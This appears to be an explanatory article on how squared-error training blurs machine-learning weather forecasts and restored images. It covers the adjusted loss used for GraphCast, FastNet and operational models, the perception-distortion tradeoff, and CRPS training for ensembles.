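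Conventional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate the future state of the atmosphere. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, learned from decades of weather records instead. It uses two recent states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, as about 86 million numbers on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart (at most 28 km). For longer forecasts, it uses its own output as the next input. GraphCast and a few similar models matched or beat the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) up to ten days ahead, but their maps are too smooth. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows GraphCast's three-and-a-half-day forecast for winter storm Eunice, which hit Europe in February 2022. The forecast storm is too weak and has lost most of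 its fine detail.

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in one of four neighbouring grid cells, and the data don't show which one. A forecaster who puts the whole storm in one cell is right a quarter of the time. Otherwise, she has a squared error of 400 in the cell the storm hits and another 400 in the cell where she predicted it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Her squared error, summed over the four cells, averages 600, while that of a forecaster who predicts no storm is always 400.

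Suppose a storm will bring a 20 m/s wind to one of four equally likely cells and leave the other three calm. The forecast that minimises squared error is the conditional mean, 5 m/s in every cell, with an error of 15² + 3 · 5² = 300. Its strongest wind is a quarter of the real one. Absolute error would not help, because each cell has only a 25% chance of being hit, so the median is zero everywhere and the forecast that minimises absolute error contains no storm.

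The double penalty was a known problem long before machine learning. A physics-based model with a finer grid produces more detail, some of it in the wrong place, so its score can get worse even as its forecasts become more realistic. The score doesn't affect that model's equations, but a model trained on squared error learns to make forecasts that reduce the penalty.

### The best amount of smoothing

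Subich and colleagues calculate how much smoothing squared error rewards. Let y be the true departure from normal conditions at some place, scaled so that its variance is 1. Let the forecast x have standard deviation s and correlation r with the truth, and let both average zero. The expected squared error is

E(x − y)² = s² + 1 − 2sr = (s − r)² + 1 − r²

For a fixed correlation r between forecast and observations, squared error is smallest when s, the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to the observed one, equals r. A perfect forecast has r = 1 and keeps its full strength, but any uncertainty lowers r, so a forecast with weaker variations has a lower squared error.

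With r = 0.6, a realistic forecast, which varies as much as the real weather (s = 1), has an expected squared error of 0.80. The blurred forecast (s = 0.6) has an expected squared error of 0.64 but keeps only 0.6², or 36%, of the variance. It is the realistic forecast multiplied by 0.6, so it has the same correlation with the real weather and contains no extra information. Its error is still a fifth lower, so a model can beat an equally skilful one on squared error just by smoothing its forecasts.

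The incentive is stronger at lower correlations. If r is below 0.5, the realistic forecast does worse than always predicting normal conditions, which has an error of 1. At r = 0.3, the realistic forecast has an error of 1.40, while the best forecast keeps 9% of the variance and has an error of 0.91.

### Small scales and long lead times

A weather map contains features of many sizes, and a forecast may predict the large ones well and the small ones badly. Meteorologists separate these features by size by writing the map as a sum of waves of different wavelengths, called spherical harmonics. A wave with total wavenumber k has a wavelength of about 40,000/k km, which is 10,000 km for k = 4 and 400 km for k = 100.

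Write P_k(y) for the power of the true map at wavenumber k, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all its waves at that scale, and P_k(x) for that of the forecast. The power spectrum shows these values for every k. The amplitude ratio, s_k, is √(P_k(x)/P_k(y)). The coherence, r_k, is the correlation between forecast and truth at that scale. Errors at different scales simply add up, so the squared error of the whole map is

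MSE = Σ_k P_k(y) · (s_k² + 1 − 2 s_k r_k)

The bracketed term is the same formula as before, so for a given coherence, squared error is lowest when the amplitude ratio equals the coherence at every scale.

Small features blur the most because the same error in position is a larger fraction of their size. Suppose a forecast gets every pattern right except for a random shift along the direction of the wave. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected coherence at wavelength λ is exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). The table compares a typical shift of 50 km with one of 200 km, which might occur later in a forecast.

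| Wavelength | Coherence, 50 km shift | Variance kept | Coherence, 200 km shift | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 1,000 km | 0.95 | 91% | 0.45 | 21% |
| 400 km | 0.73 | 54% | 0.01 | under 0.1% |
| 200 km | 0.29 | 8% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |

A 50 km shift hardly affects a continental weather pattern, but it removes most of the variance at a scale of 200 km. Errors grow with lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), so the blurring spreads to larger features. Real forecasts also get the shapes of features wrong, which lowers the coherence further.

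### What happens in trained models

If this account is right, a model's amplitude ratio should follow its coherence. Subich and colleagues tracked both while training a coarser version of GraphCast, for temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and a wavelength of about 400 km. After a brief adjustment from random outputs, the two stayed close together. The model learned to smooth this scale faster than it learned to predict it, so it first smoothed the scale and then partly sharpened it again as its predictions improved. When training extended to forecasts of up to three days, the longer forecasts became smoother.

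*Learning to Advect* (2026), which introduces the weather model PARADIS, reports that PARADIS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all approach the ratio that minimises squared error. A similar relationship holds for absolute error under mild assumptions.

The full-resolution GraphCast loses a lot of detail. Its five-day forecasts are missing a quarter of the energy at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of about 1,250 km, although its grid points are less than 30 km apart. They are missing a larger share at shorter wavelengths.

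Results do not match the theory exactly, however. The UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute trained their weather model, FastNet, on sequences of up to 12 six-hour steps. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that the blurring from multi-step training lowered the error up to seven steps. Beyond that, the forecasts became blurrier without a matching reduction in squared error.

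A model that forecasts the conditional mean of rainfall should produce maps about as smooth as the average of many separate forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. *Quantification of 6-hour precipitation field smoothing in deterministic Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasts* (Csontos, Leelőssy and Varga, 2026) compared ECMWF's AI model with such an average. Over the lead times used in training, the smoothness matched outside the tropics, where large weather systems bring most of the rain, but not in the tropics, where most rain comes from convection, such as thunderstorms. The model that minimises squared error is therefore a good guide to a real model's output only where the real model has come close to it.

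### A loss that does not reward weak forecasts

The squared-error formula can also take this form:

s² + 1 − 2sr = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r)

The first term penalises the wrong strength and the second penalises the wrong pattern. Because the second term depends on s, the forecast's strength, a model that cannot improve its pattern can still lower that penalty by making the whole pattern weaker.

Subich and colleagues replace that s with the larger of s² and 1. For the whole map, their adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) is

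AMSE = Σ_k [(√P_k(x) − √P_k(y))² + 2 · max(P_k(x), P_k(y)) · (1 − r_k)]

When s is below 1, the penalty for the wrong pattern no longer depends on s, so strengthening the forecast always lowers the loss. When s is above 1, both terms grow with s. The loss is therefore lowest at s = 1 for any fixed correlation. The table applies both losses to the earlier example with r = 0.6.

| Standard deviation of forecast, s | Variance relative to truth | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
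|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always normal conditions) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 (blurred) | 36% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1 (realistic) | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 (too strong) | 144% | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The adjusted loss equals squared error for a realistic forecast. It is zero only for a perfect forecast, and it has no extra settings to tune. NeuralGCM, an earlier model that combines physics with machine learning, was instead trained with a weighted mixture of several losses, which required choosing the weights and the scales to which each loss applied.

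The loss has to compare the variation in the two maps separately at each scale. If it compared only the total variation, a model could make up for missing small features by exaggerating the large ones.

Changing the loss may also affect what a model learns. Under squared error, raising r by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.02s, so if a model has blurred some scale to s = 0.2, the same improvement in r lowers the loss by only a fifth as much as it would at full strength. Under the adjusted loss, the reduction is 0.02 for any s up to 1. This resembles the problem with weighted losses for X-rays, where a loss with the right optimum could still give a weak incentive to learn useful features. Subich and colleagues suggest that using the adjusted loss from the start might improve predictions of fine detail, but they also think the early smoothing under squared error might speed up training. They left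 the test for later because of its cost.

### Results on GraphCast

The researchers started from the public version of GraphCast and continued its training with the new loss, first on single six-hour steps and then on sequences of up to 12 steps. This took 26.2 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They then tested the retrained model on the weather of 2022, which was not in the training data.

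The new forecasts were much sharper. GraphCast's effective resolution, the smallest scale at which a model behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calls this the largest single improvement from a change of loss function in the literature. The improvement is real, but calling it eightfold would be misleading because the two numbers measure different things. The 1,250 km is the wavelength at which the original model has lost a quarter of its energy. The fine-tuned model loses only a little energy at intermediate scales and recovers it at finer ones, so a threshold for lost energy would give a very unstable result. Subich and colleagues therefore used the point at which long forecasts begin to have too much energy, around wavenumber 250, or 160 km.

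A drawback of the method is that its longer forecasts contain more variation than the real atmosphere at scales below 160 km. The problem was worse in a version trained only on single steps, which had excess variation below about 450 km and made less accurate longer forecasts at every scale.

The clearest practical gain was for tropical cyclones. Both versions of the model put Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made it far too weak. Across the cyclones of summer 2022, the two versions had equivalent position errors, but the original underestimated intensity by more as the lead time grew. The fine-tuned model stayed about as close to observed intensities as ECMWF's analysis, the best-estimate map used as its starting point, which itself makes cyclones somewhat too weak. The equivalent position errors make sense because winds on scales of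 thousands of kilometres steer a cyclone, and squared error barely blurs those winds. It blurs the cyclone itself more because the cyclone is much smaller.

Strong surface winds also became more realistic. Temperature extremes were already realistic in the original model, probably because surface temperature depends heavily on elevation, which the model receives as a fixed input.

A sharp map could still be full of meaningless noise. To check for this, Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts that started at 12-hour intervals but predicted the same moment. The spread within such a group should roughly match its error, but the original model's forecasts were too similar. Fine-tuning with the adjusted loss increased the spread and hardly changed the error of the group's average. The CRPS, which scores the whole group as a probability forecast, improved for most variables, but for precipitation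 it worsened at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. Rain is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves is less natural.

Some of the improvement in CRPS came from the additional training rather than the new loss. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with squared error and with absolute error. The table gives the CRPS at 7.5 days (lower is better).

| Variable | Original | Further training on squared error | On absolute error | On adjusted loss |
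|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) | 162.5 | 155.7 | 155.4 | 153.3 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 1.003 | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.935 |
| Humidity at 700 hPa (g/kg) | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| West–east wind at 850 hPa (m/s) | 1.904 | 1.886 | 1.859 | 1.882 |

For geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) and temperature, further training on squared error gave roughly three quarters of the total gain. For humidity and wind, absolute error did better than the adjusted loss. Only the adjusted loss kept the fine scales sharp. The evidence that it restores detail is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves probability forecasts.

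The new loss also seems to restore the strength of small features more than it improves their placement. When the researchers filtered the Eunice forecasts to emphasise features smaller than about 800 km, both versions showed very similar structures, but the original's were weaker. Correct power at every scale does not guarantee a possible weather map, because waves of the same strengths can combine into a compact storm or into scattered ripples. The researchers describe correct power as necessary for a physically plausible forecast but do not claim that it is sufficient. Other developers train models to produce many possible forecasts instead of a single best map, for instance with the CRPS as the loss.

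### The FastNet experiments

In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested the adjusted loss on a separate model with a coarser grid of about one degree. They first trained FastNet on squared error, then fine-tuned it with the adjusted loss.

Dunstan and colleagues found that they needed extra weights, because large weather systems contain far more energy than small ones. Between wavelengths of 5,000 km and 1,000 km, power falls roughly as k⁻³, where k is the wavenumber, so halving the wavelength cuts power by a factor of eight. Errors at small scales therefore have little effect on the total loss, even after the adjustment. Dunstan and colleagues gave small scales more weight. They also rebalanced the variables, because otherwise wind and humidity counted too much and temperature and geopotential too little. Using the loss well may therefore require choosing weights, although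 the loss itself has no settings.

The fine-tuned model kept much more of the real variation at intermediate and small scales than the squared-error version, and its root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) was only a few per cent higher. Such a small increase is plausible. When forecast and truth have a correlation of 0.6, restoring the forecast's variation to full strength adds 0.16 to the squared error per unit of true variance. If the affected scales hold 1% of the map's variance, the added squared error is only 0.16% of the map's total variance.

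For Hurricane Ian, the version trained on squared error greatly underestimated the peak winds. The version trained on the adjusted loss recovered more of the storm's structure at long lead times, though both versions made its central pressure too high. In three-day forecasts of the most intense storms of 2022, the squared-error version more often made the central pressure too low and the winds too weak, which is physically inconsistent because lower central pressure normally brings stronger winds. With the adjusted loss, errors in pressure and wind were more often consistent with each other, but the model sometimes made extreme winds too strong.

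Changing the loss did not fix the excess power that both versions had at wavelengths near 400 km, which matches the spacing of the mesh on which FastNet does its internal calculations. The excess appeared as honeycomb patterns in wind maps derived from the forecasts. For some variables, this false detail improved the measured spectrum at long lead times because it replaced power that blurring had removed, and a spectrum alone can't distinguish a real storm from an artefact of the same size.

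Dunstan and colleagues removed most of the honeycomb by adding the slopes of each map to the loss, so that the model also had to predict how quickly pressure or temperature changes from place to place. On its own, this change raised the RMSE. In five-day forecasts of Storm Ciarán, for instance, the model produced a smoother and more plausible wind field but put the storm's centre too far west.

They also changed how the loss treats wind. Most models predict wind as a west–east component and a south–north component. Suppose the wind will certainly blow at 20 m/s, but its direction is equally likely to be 60° north or 60° south of due east. The northward and southward components average to zero, and the mean eastward component is 20 · cos 60° = 10 m/s. Squared error on the components is therefore lowest on average for a forecast of half the true speed. They added a separate term for speed and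 scored direction separately, which reduced this bias, although the very strongest forecast winds were still too weak.

FastNet v1.1 combines all three changes. Its squared error is close to that of the version trained on squared error alone, and it keeps the gains in sharpness, wind speed and physical consistency. This suggests that forecasts can be made more realistic with only a small increase in squared error, although the comparison used a 1.5° grid that removes some of the finest detail. The result doesn't refute the trade-off in the formula, which applies when correlation is fixed. Dunstan and colleagues call the results a proof of principle and did not search for the best settings. Meteorological Technology International, a trade publication, has reported that FastNet is not yet operational.

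Researchers are also adapting the loss to regional models, which cannot easily use waves that span the globe. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares squared error, a version of the adjusted loss for flat maps, and a loss based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the map. In 24-hour forecasts, squared error lost a little fine detail in temperature and much more in wind and rain. The adjusted loss recovered some of the lost detail, and the wavelet loss came closer to the reference over a wider range of scales. The models' ordinary accuracy scores differed much less, so they would have shown little of the improvement. The adjusted loss also appears in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026), a study of how weather models improve with size and training.

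### Use in operational forecasting

The US National Weather Service now uses a loss of this kind in its operational AI model, AIGFS, which it built from GraphCast. Shortly before version 1.0 went into service, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that AIGFS predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than the agency's physics-based model but intensity somewhat worse, as would be expected if the loss blurs its forecasts.

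On 27 July 2026, version 1.1 replaced squared error at each grid point with a spherical harmonic loss that uses wind speed and direction. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) reports better cyclone intensity and rain forecasts and less blurring at long lead times. The upgrade also included training on forecasts of up to 72 hours and fine-tuning on four years of the agency's analyses. The notice gives only the combined effect of the three changes, so it does not show how much the new loss contributed.

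The *Change Log* from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, instead lists the new loss under version 1.0, from December 2025, and describes hurricane intensity forecasts as now comparable to the physics-based model's. The later date seems more likely because it comes from the official notice and is consistent with the weak cyclones that Wang and colleagues reported for version 1.0.

Canada's weather service employs the inventors of the adjusted loss but took a different approach. In May 2026, Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced a hybrid system that combines a physics-based model with GEML, an AI model built from GraphCast's code. The agency acknowledged that AI models smooth out finer details, which can make forecasts of some extreme weather less accurate. The GEML version chosen for the hybrid was still trained on squared error, as Separovic, Husain and colleagues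 (2026) explain in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*. The hybrid pulls the physics-based forecast towards GEML only at wavelengths above roughly 2,200 km, where GEML is accurate and blurring is mild, and leaves the smaller features to the physics-based model.

Separovic and colleagues are testing a second version of GEML, fine-tuned with the adjusted loss, for short-range forecasts in which the AI model would also guide smaller scales. By a strict measure, its resolution improved from wavenumber 16 to 32, or from about 2,500 km to 1,250 km, a much smaller gain than the main one reported for GraphCast. Its coherence closely matched the squared-error version's until about day five, then became lower at large scales.

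In the hybrid system, the sharper GEML gave better short-range forecasts than the blurred one, but its RMSE was up to 10% higher beyond day three in winter and day six in summer. The two hybrids also differed in which variables and scales they took from GEML, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

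## Accuracy against realism in image restoration

A restoration program takes a damaged image and estimates the clean original. It may remove noise (denoising), sharpen a blurred photograph (deblurring), fill in missing parts (inpainting) or enlarge a small image (super-resolution). The damage usually destroys information, so many clean images fit the same damaged one. For example, enlarging an image to four times its width and height requires 16 pixels for every pixel in the input, and many different sets of 16 pixels have the same average.

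Suppose a blurred scan leaves a 10% chance of a small bright lesion and a 90% chance of normal tissue. If a lesion has a brightness of 1 and normal tissue 0, the conditional mean, 0.1, minimises expected squared error. Imaging researchers call this the posterior mean. The restored image shows a faint smudge that no clean scan would contain. In a photograph of hair, the posterior mean blurs separate strands into a smooth patch, just as averaging smooths storms in weather forecasts.

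### Two kinds of distance

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, separate two qualities people want from a restored image, accuracy and realism. Distortion measures inaccuracy as the distance between the restored image and its original. The developer chooses a measure that is zero when the two match, such as squared error, and averages it over many images. Researchers often convert squared error into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by about 3 decibels (dB) each time the squared error halves.

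Perceptual quality, or realism, is the extent to which restored images look like real ones, whether or not they match their originals. Blau and Michaeli define it by a distance between the distribution of real images and that of the program's outputs. One such distance is the total variation, d_TV. If an observer sees one image that is equally likely to be real or restored, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½ · d_TV, which is no better than chance when the distance is zero.

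A program that ignores its input and returns a random real photograph has perfect realism, because no observer can tell its outputs from real images. It is still useless for restoration, because its distortion is very large.

### Why a better distortion measure is not enough

Many imaging researchers blame squared error for blurry results and have looked for a distortion measure that would make images realistic. Zero-one loss, for example, favours the most likely original over an average. Blau and Michaeli compared the two losses on noisy images made of small tiles. Ten in eleven tiles contained a handwritten digit and the rest were blank. The posterior mean, which minimises squared error, produced blurry digits. The most likely tile was always sharp, but it was blank more and more often as the noise increased, because the blank tile had a probability of 1 in 11 while each of the 54,000 digit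 tiles had a probability of 1 in 59,400.

They prove that this problem is general. If the damage destroys information and a distortion measure has a unique best restoration, minimising that measure cannot reliably give the outputs the distribution of real images. The best restoration of an input depends on which originals could have produced it, not on how often that input occurs. If some inputs become more common, the mix of originals changes too. The outputs can match every such change only if the program uses posterior sampling, which means picking at random from the possible originals for each input, in proportion to their probability. But picking at random among several outputs can minimise distortion only if they are all equally good, and then the best restoration is not unique. Where several restorations are equally good, at least one way of choosing among them gives the wrong distribution.

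The tradeoff between accuracy and realism can be drawn as a curve. For each maximum permitted distortion D, let P(D) be the smallest distance any program can achieve between the distribution of its outputs and that of real images. Raising D still permits every program that met the lower limit, so P(D) never increases as D increases.

For most common distances between distributions, the curve is also convex. If a coin toss decides which of two programs restores each image, the combination's distortion is the average of the two programs' distortions, and its distance from real images is at most the average of their distances. When each program is the best at its own level of distortion, the best program at the average level must be at least as realistic as this combination. Because the curve is convex, a slight gain in accuracy near the minimum distortion causes a large loss of realism, and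 a slight gain in realism when it is almost perfect causes a large increase in distortion.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution programs on six distortion measures. No program had both the lowest distortion and the highest realism. Among programs near the limit, the more accurate ones were less realistic, but programs far from it could still improve in both respects.

### The cost of perfect realism

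Let X be the original, X\* the posterior mean and D\* its expected squared error, which is the lowest possible. Any other restoration X̂ has an expected squared error of

E‖X − X̂‖² = D\* + E‖X̂ − X\*‖²

The second term is the added error from moving away from the posterior mean. A posterior sample has the same distribution around X\* as the original, so the second term also equals D\*, and the total is 2D\*. Posterior samples also have exactly the distribution of real images, so perfect realism is achievable with at most twice the minimum squared error, an increase of no more than 3 dB.

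In the scan example, the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.1 · 0.9² + 0.9 · 0.1² = 0.09. A posterior sampler draws a full lesion 10% of the time and normal tissue otherwise. It is wrong with probability 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18, and each wrong draw has a squared error of 1, so its expected squared error is 0.18, twice that of the posterior mean.

Most tasks allow a cheaper solution. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square change that turns one distribution into the other. If P\* is the distance between the posterior means and real images, the lowest squared error at a distance P is

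D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)², for P between 0 and P\*

The best program moves the posterior means straight towards the distribution of real images, from distance P\* to distance P. The extra error is the square of the distance moved, (P\* − P)², so closing half of the distance adds only a quarter of the extra error needed for perfect realism.

In the simplest example, the "image" is a single number. The original x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is y = x + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The posterior mean is y/2.

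| Restoration | Expected squared error | Standard deviation of outputs (originals: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, y/2 | 0.500 | 0.71 |
| Halfway, 0.604y | 0.521 | 0.85 |
| Best with perfect realism, y/√2 | 0.586 | 1 |
| Posterior sample, y/2 plus random noise of variance 0.5 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Random draw that ignores y | 2.000 | 1 |

The posterior means vary too little, so an observer could tell them from originals up to 58% of the time. Multiplying y by 1/√2 instead of 1/2 restores the full variation but raises the squared error by 17%. A posterior sample restores it by adding random noise, which doubles the posterior mean's squared error.

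Freirich and colleagues show that posterior sampling is the best realistic method if the input determines some features of the image exactly and contains no information about the others. The scan is an example, because nothing in the input distinguishes patients with a lesion from those without. Freirich and colleagues consider this situation unlikely in most practical tasks, where the input gives partial information about many features.

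### Moving along the curve

A developer can choose a point on the curve by adding a term that rewards realism to the loss. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network is trained to distinguish outputs from real images, and the restoration network is trained with an adversarial loss to make its outputs harder to distinguish. Blau and Michaeli trained such networks on the noisy digits with squared error plus λ times the adversarial loss. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.3, the digits changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. They had to train a new network for each value of λ.

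Averaging the outputs of two existing programs is often easier. Freirich and colleagues proved that weighted averages of the posterior mean and the best perfectly realistic restoration cover the whole trade-off curve between accuracy and realism. They tested this on super-resolution with EDSR, which has low squared error, and ESRGAN, which produces sharp images. A mixture of 12% EDSR and 88% ESRGAN had nearly the same root mean squared error as a third program, SRGAN (18.15 against 18.09), but the mixture's small patches were statistically closer to those of real images.

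Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, aim directly for the most accurate restoration with perfect realism. Their method, PMRF, has two training stages:

1. A network learns to predict the posterior mean by minimising squared error.
2. A second network learns to turn posterior means into realistic images. The researchers take a posterior mean with a little added noise, draw a straight line from it to the original, and train the network to predict the direction of the line from a random point on it.

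To restore an image, PMRF starts at the posterior mean and follows the predicted directions in small steps, 25 in the main tests. The second stage also minimises squared error, so where many lines pass through the same point, the network learns their average direction. Under certain mathematical conditions, following this average direction carries the posterior means to the distribution of real images. Squared error causes blur when the network predicts the image itself, but not when it predicts a direction. In the single-number example, PMRF without the added noise reaches the optimum, 0.586.

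On 3,000 artificially damaged photographs of faces, PMRF had the best PSNR (26.37 dB) and the best Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) (37.46, where lower is better) of the 11 programs tested. FID compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in restored and real images. DifFace came second on FID (38.43) but had a PSNR of only 24.80 dB, and BFRffusion came second on PSNR (26.21 dB) but had an FID of 41.53.

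These programs had been trained on different kinds of damage, so the researchers also compared methods with the same network design and training settings. PMRF had lower squared error than posterior sampling in most tasks, with similar or better realism. For denoising, a simpler flow that started from the noisy image did about as well as PMRF.

Real damaged photographs have no clean original to compare with, so Ohayon and colleagues measured the distance between each restoration and an estimate of the posterior mean. If the estimate is good, ranking programs by this distance also ranks them by squared error, by the formula for E‖X − X̂‖². PMRF came first on all four collections of real photographs.

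### One model with an adjustable setting

Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, get a range of restorations from one network by changing a setting called the lookahead. They mix each clean training image with noise, in the proportions s and 1 − s. Their network predicts the average direction of travel, v, between s and a later point t, on a path that ends at a clean image when t = 1. The restoration is

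D(x) = x + (1 − s) · v(x, s, t)

Setting the lookahead t to s gives the posterior mean, and setting it to 1 follows the path to its end, where the outputs should have the distribution of real images. In the single-number example, the input is y/2 and s = 0.5. A lookahead of 0.5 gives y/2, and a lookahead of 1 gives y/√2. A lookahead of 0.75 gives 0.618y, which has an error of 0.528 and closes 57% of the distance to perfect realism. For normal distributions with the same variance in every direction, the researchers prove that every lookahead gives a point on the optimal curve.

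They have no such proof for photographs. For tasks other than denoising, they alternate the network with corrections that bring the image closer to the damaged input, so the lookahead also affects how well the result fits that input. The table gives their results for human faces (CelebA) and animal faces (AFHQ).

| Task | PSNR, t = s (dB) | PSNR, t = 1 (dB) | FID, t = s | FID, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
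| CelebA, 90% of pixels missing | 27.29 | 26.03 | 48.88 | 46.79 |
| CelebA, motion blur | 29.79 | 29.42 | 53.65 | 52.61 |
| AFHQ, 90% of pixels missing | 24.99 | 23.23 | 13.49 | 9.11 |
| AFHQ, motion blur | 25.40 | 23.31 | 20.37 | 14.04 |

Realism improved in all four tasks, but squared error rose by roughly 9% to 62%. A posterior-sampling method called DPS-ODE was more realistic than the endpoint, as measured by FID, on both tasks with missing pixels. When a whole block of the image was missing, realism stopped improving steadily as the lookahead approached 1. Training took about ten days on eight processors, compared with four for an ordinary flow model.

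### Invented detail

A loss that rewards realism encourages a program to fill gaps with convincing guesses. In the scan example, the posterior sampler's restorations all look genuine, and 10% of them contain a sharp lesion, but nothing in the input shows which patients have one. As a result, nine in ten of the lesions it draws are false, and nine in ten patients with a real lesion get a scan that looks normal.

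Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, call such false details hallucinations and link them to uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error for a given input, which equals the variance if the error is normally distributed. They prove that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the task.

This doesn't contradict the lower-error solution in the single-number example, because Cohen and colleagues use a stricter definition of realism. They require the restorations of each input to have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced it. If y = 2, those originals have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, whereas y/√2 is always 1.41. Its outputs have the right distribution only when taken across all inputs. Only the posterior sample meets the stricter standard, and its error variance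 is 1.0, twice the inherent 0.5.

In their tests of super-resolution and inpainting programs, the more realistic ones generally had higher uncertainty. They used an upper bound on uncertainty because the entropy of whole images is very hard to estimate. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of how much a program invents. A program that always adds the same false lesion to the same scan has the lowest possible uncertainty by this definition, because its output for that scan never varies.

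Programs that always return the same output for the same input have a different weakness. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) prove that the closer such a program comes to the stricter kind of realism, the more sensitive it must be to small changes in the input, because it can reproduce the range of possible originals only by jumping between them when the input barely changes. They also show that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity to change an automated decision based on the restored image. With a medical scan, a little noise in the input might determine whether the restored image shows a lesion.

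Low squared error doesn't make a medical image safe either. A restoration that leaves out the lesion has an expected squared error of 0.10, just above the minimum of 0.09. In an image with millions of pixels, this difference would hardly affect the score.

### Choosing a loss for a purpose

Someone restoring a family portrait may want a convincing face and not mind if the eyelashes are wrong. An astronomer measuring the total light from a faint galaxy needs posterior means, just as the reservoir manager needed mean rainfall. A police officer may have a blurred image of a number plate whose last character is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. A program trained on squared error produces an overlap of the two, which is ugly but shows that the character is unreadable. A program trained for realism produces a crisp 3 or 8, with an even chance of identifying the wrong car.

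No single loss suits all three, so a developer needs to know what the image is for before choosing one. Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting a measure of distortion and a measure of realism, and ruling out a program only if another beats it on both.

For some purposes, one restored image is not enough, however good the loss. A doctor could instead look at several posterior samples of the same scan. With 30 samples, there is a 96% chance that at least one shows the lesion, and the share of samples showing it estimates the probability that it is there.

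## Training on scores for probability forecasts

Weather services have long run a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treated the share of runs with rain as the chance of rain. Meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. To train a machine-learning model to produce an ensemble, developers need a loss that compares a distribution of forecasts with the one outcome that occurs.

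Proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities, do this. A rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the CRPS, the usual choice for amounts such as rainfall or wind speed. For a forecast distribution and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own it would be lowest if every draw were the median. The second term gives credit for spread, which makes it worthwhile to forecast the full range of outcomes. When the forecast is a single value, the second term is zero and the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

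On the rain days, there is a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of 10 mm. If the forecast is this true distribution, the first term is 3 on a dry day and 7 on a wet one. Two draws from the forecast differ 42% of the time, always by 10 mm, so their average difference is 4.2 and the second term, which is half of that, is 2.1. Subtracting it gives a score of 0.9 on dry days and 4.9 on wet days, which averages 2.1. A flat forecast of zero averages 3, the same as its mean absolute error. A forecaster who gives 10 mm a probability of p, and no rain the rest, has an expected score of 2.1 + 10(p − 0.3)², which is 2.5 for a 50% chance and 7 for certain rain.

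### Training a small ensemble

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble model that ECMWF trained on this score. The network receives random noise along with the current weather, so runs with different noise produce different forecasts. In training, the developers run the network two or four times on each past case, score the forecasts against what happened, and adjust the parameters to lower the score.

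With so few members, the choice of CRPS estimator matters. The standard formula averages the distance over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Those self-pairs have zero distance, so with two members the credit for spread is half what it should be. On the rain days, the expected score becomes 3 − p + 5p², which is lowest at p = 0.1. A model trained on this estimate would learn to forecast a 10% chance of rain instead of 30%, even though the CRPS itself is a proper score.

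The "fair" CRPS leaves out the self-pairs and moves the best forecast back to 30%. But if one of two members is exactly right, the two terms cancel whatever the other member is, so forecasts of 0 mm and 500 mm on a dry day get a perfect score. The low-precision arithmetic common in training makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore use a mixture of 95% fair and 5% standard CRPS. With two members, the best forecast under this mixture is a 29.5% chance on the rain days.

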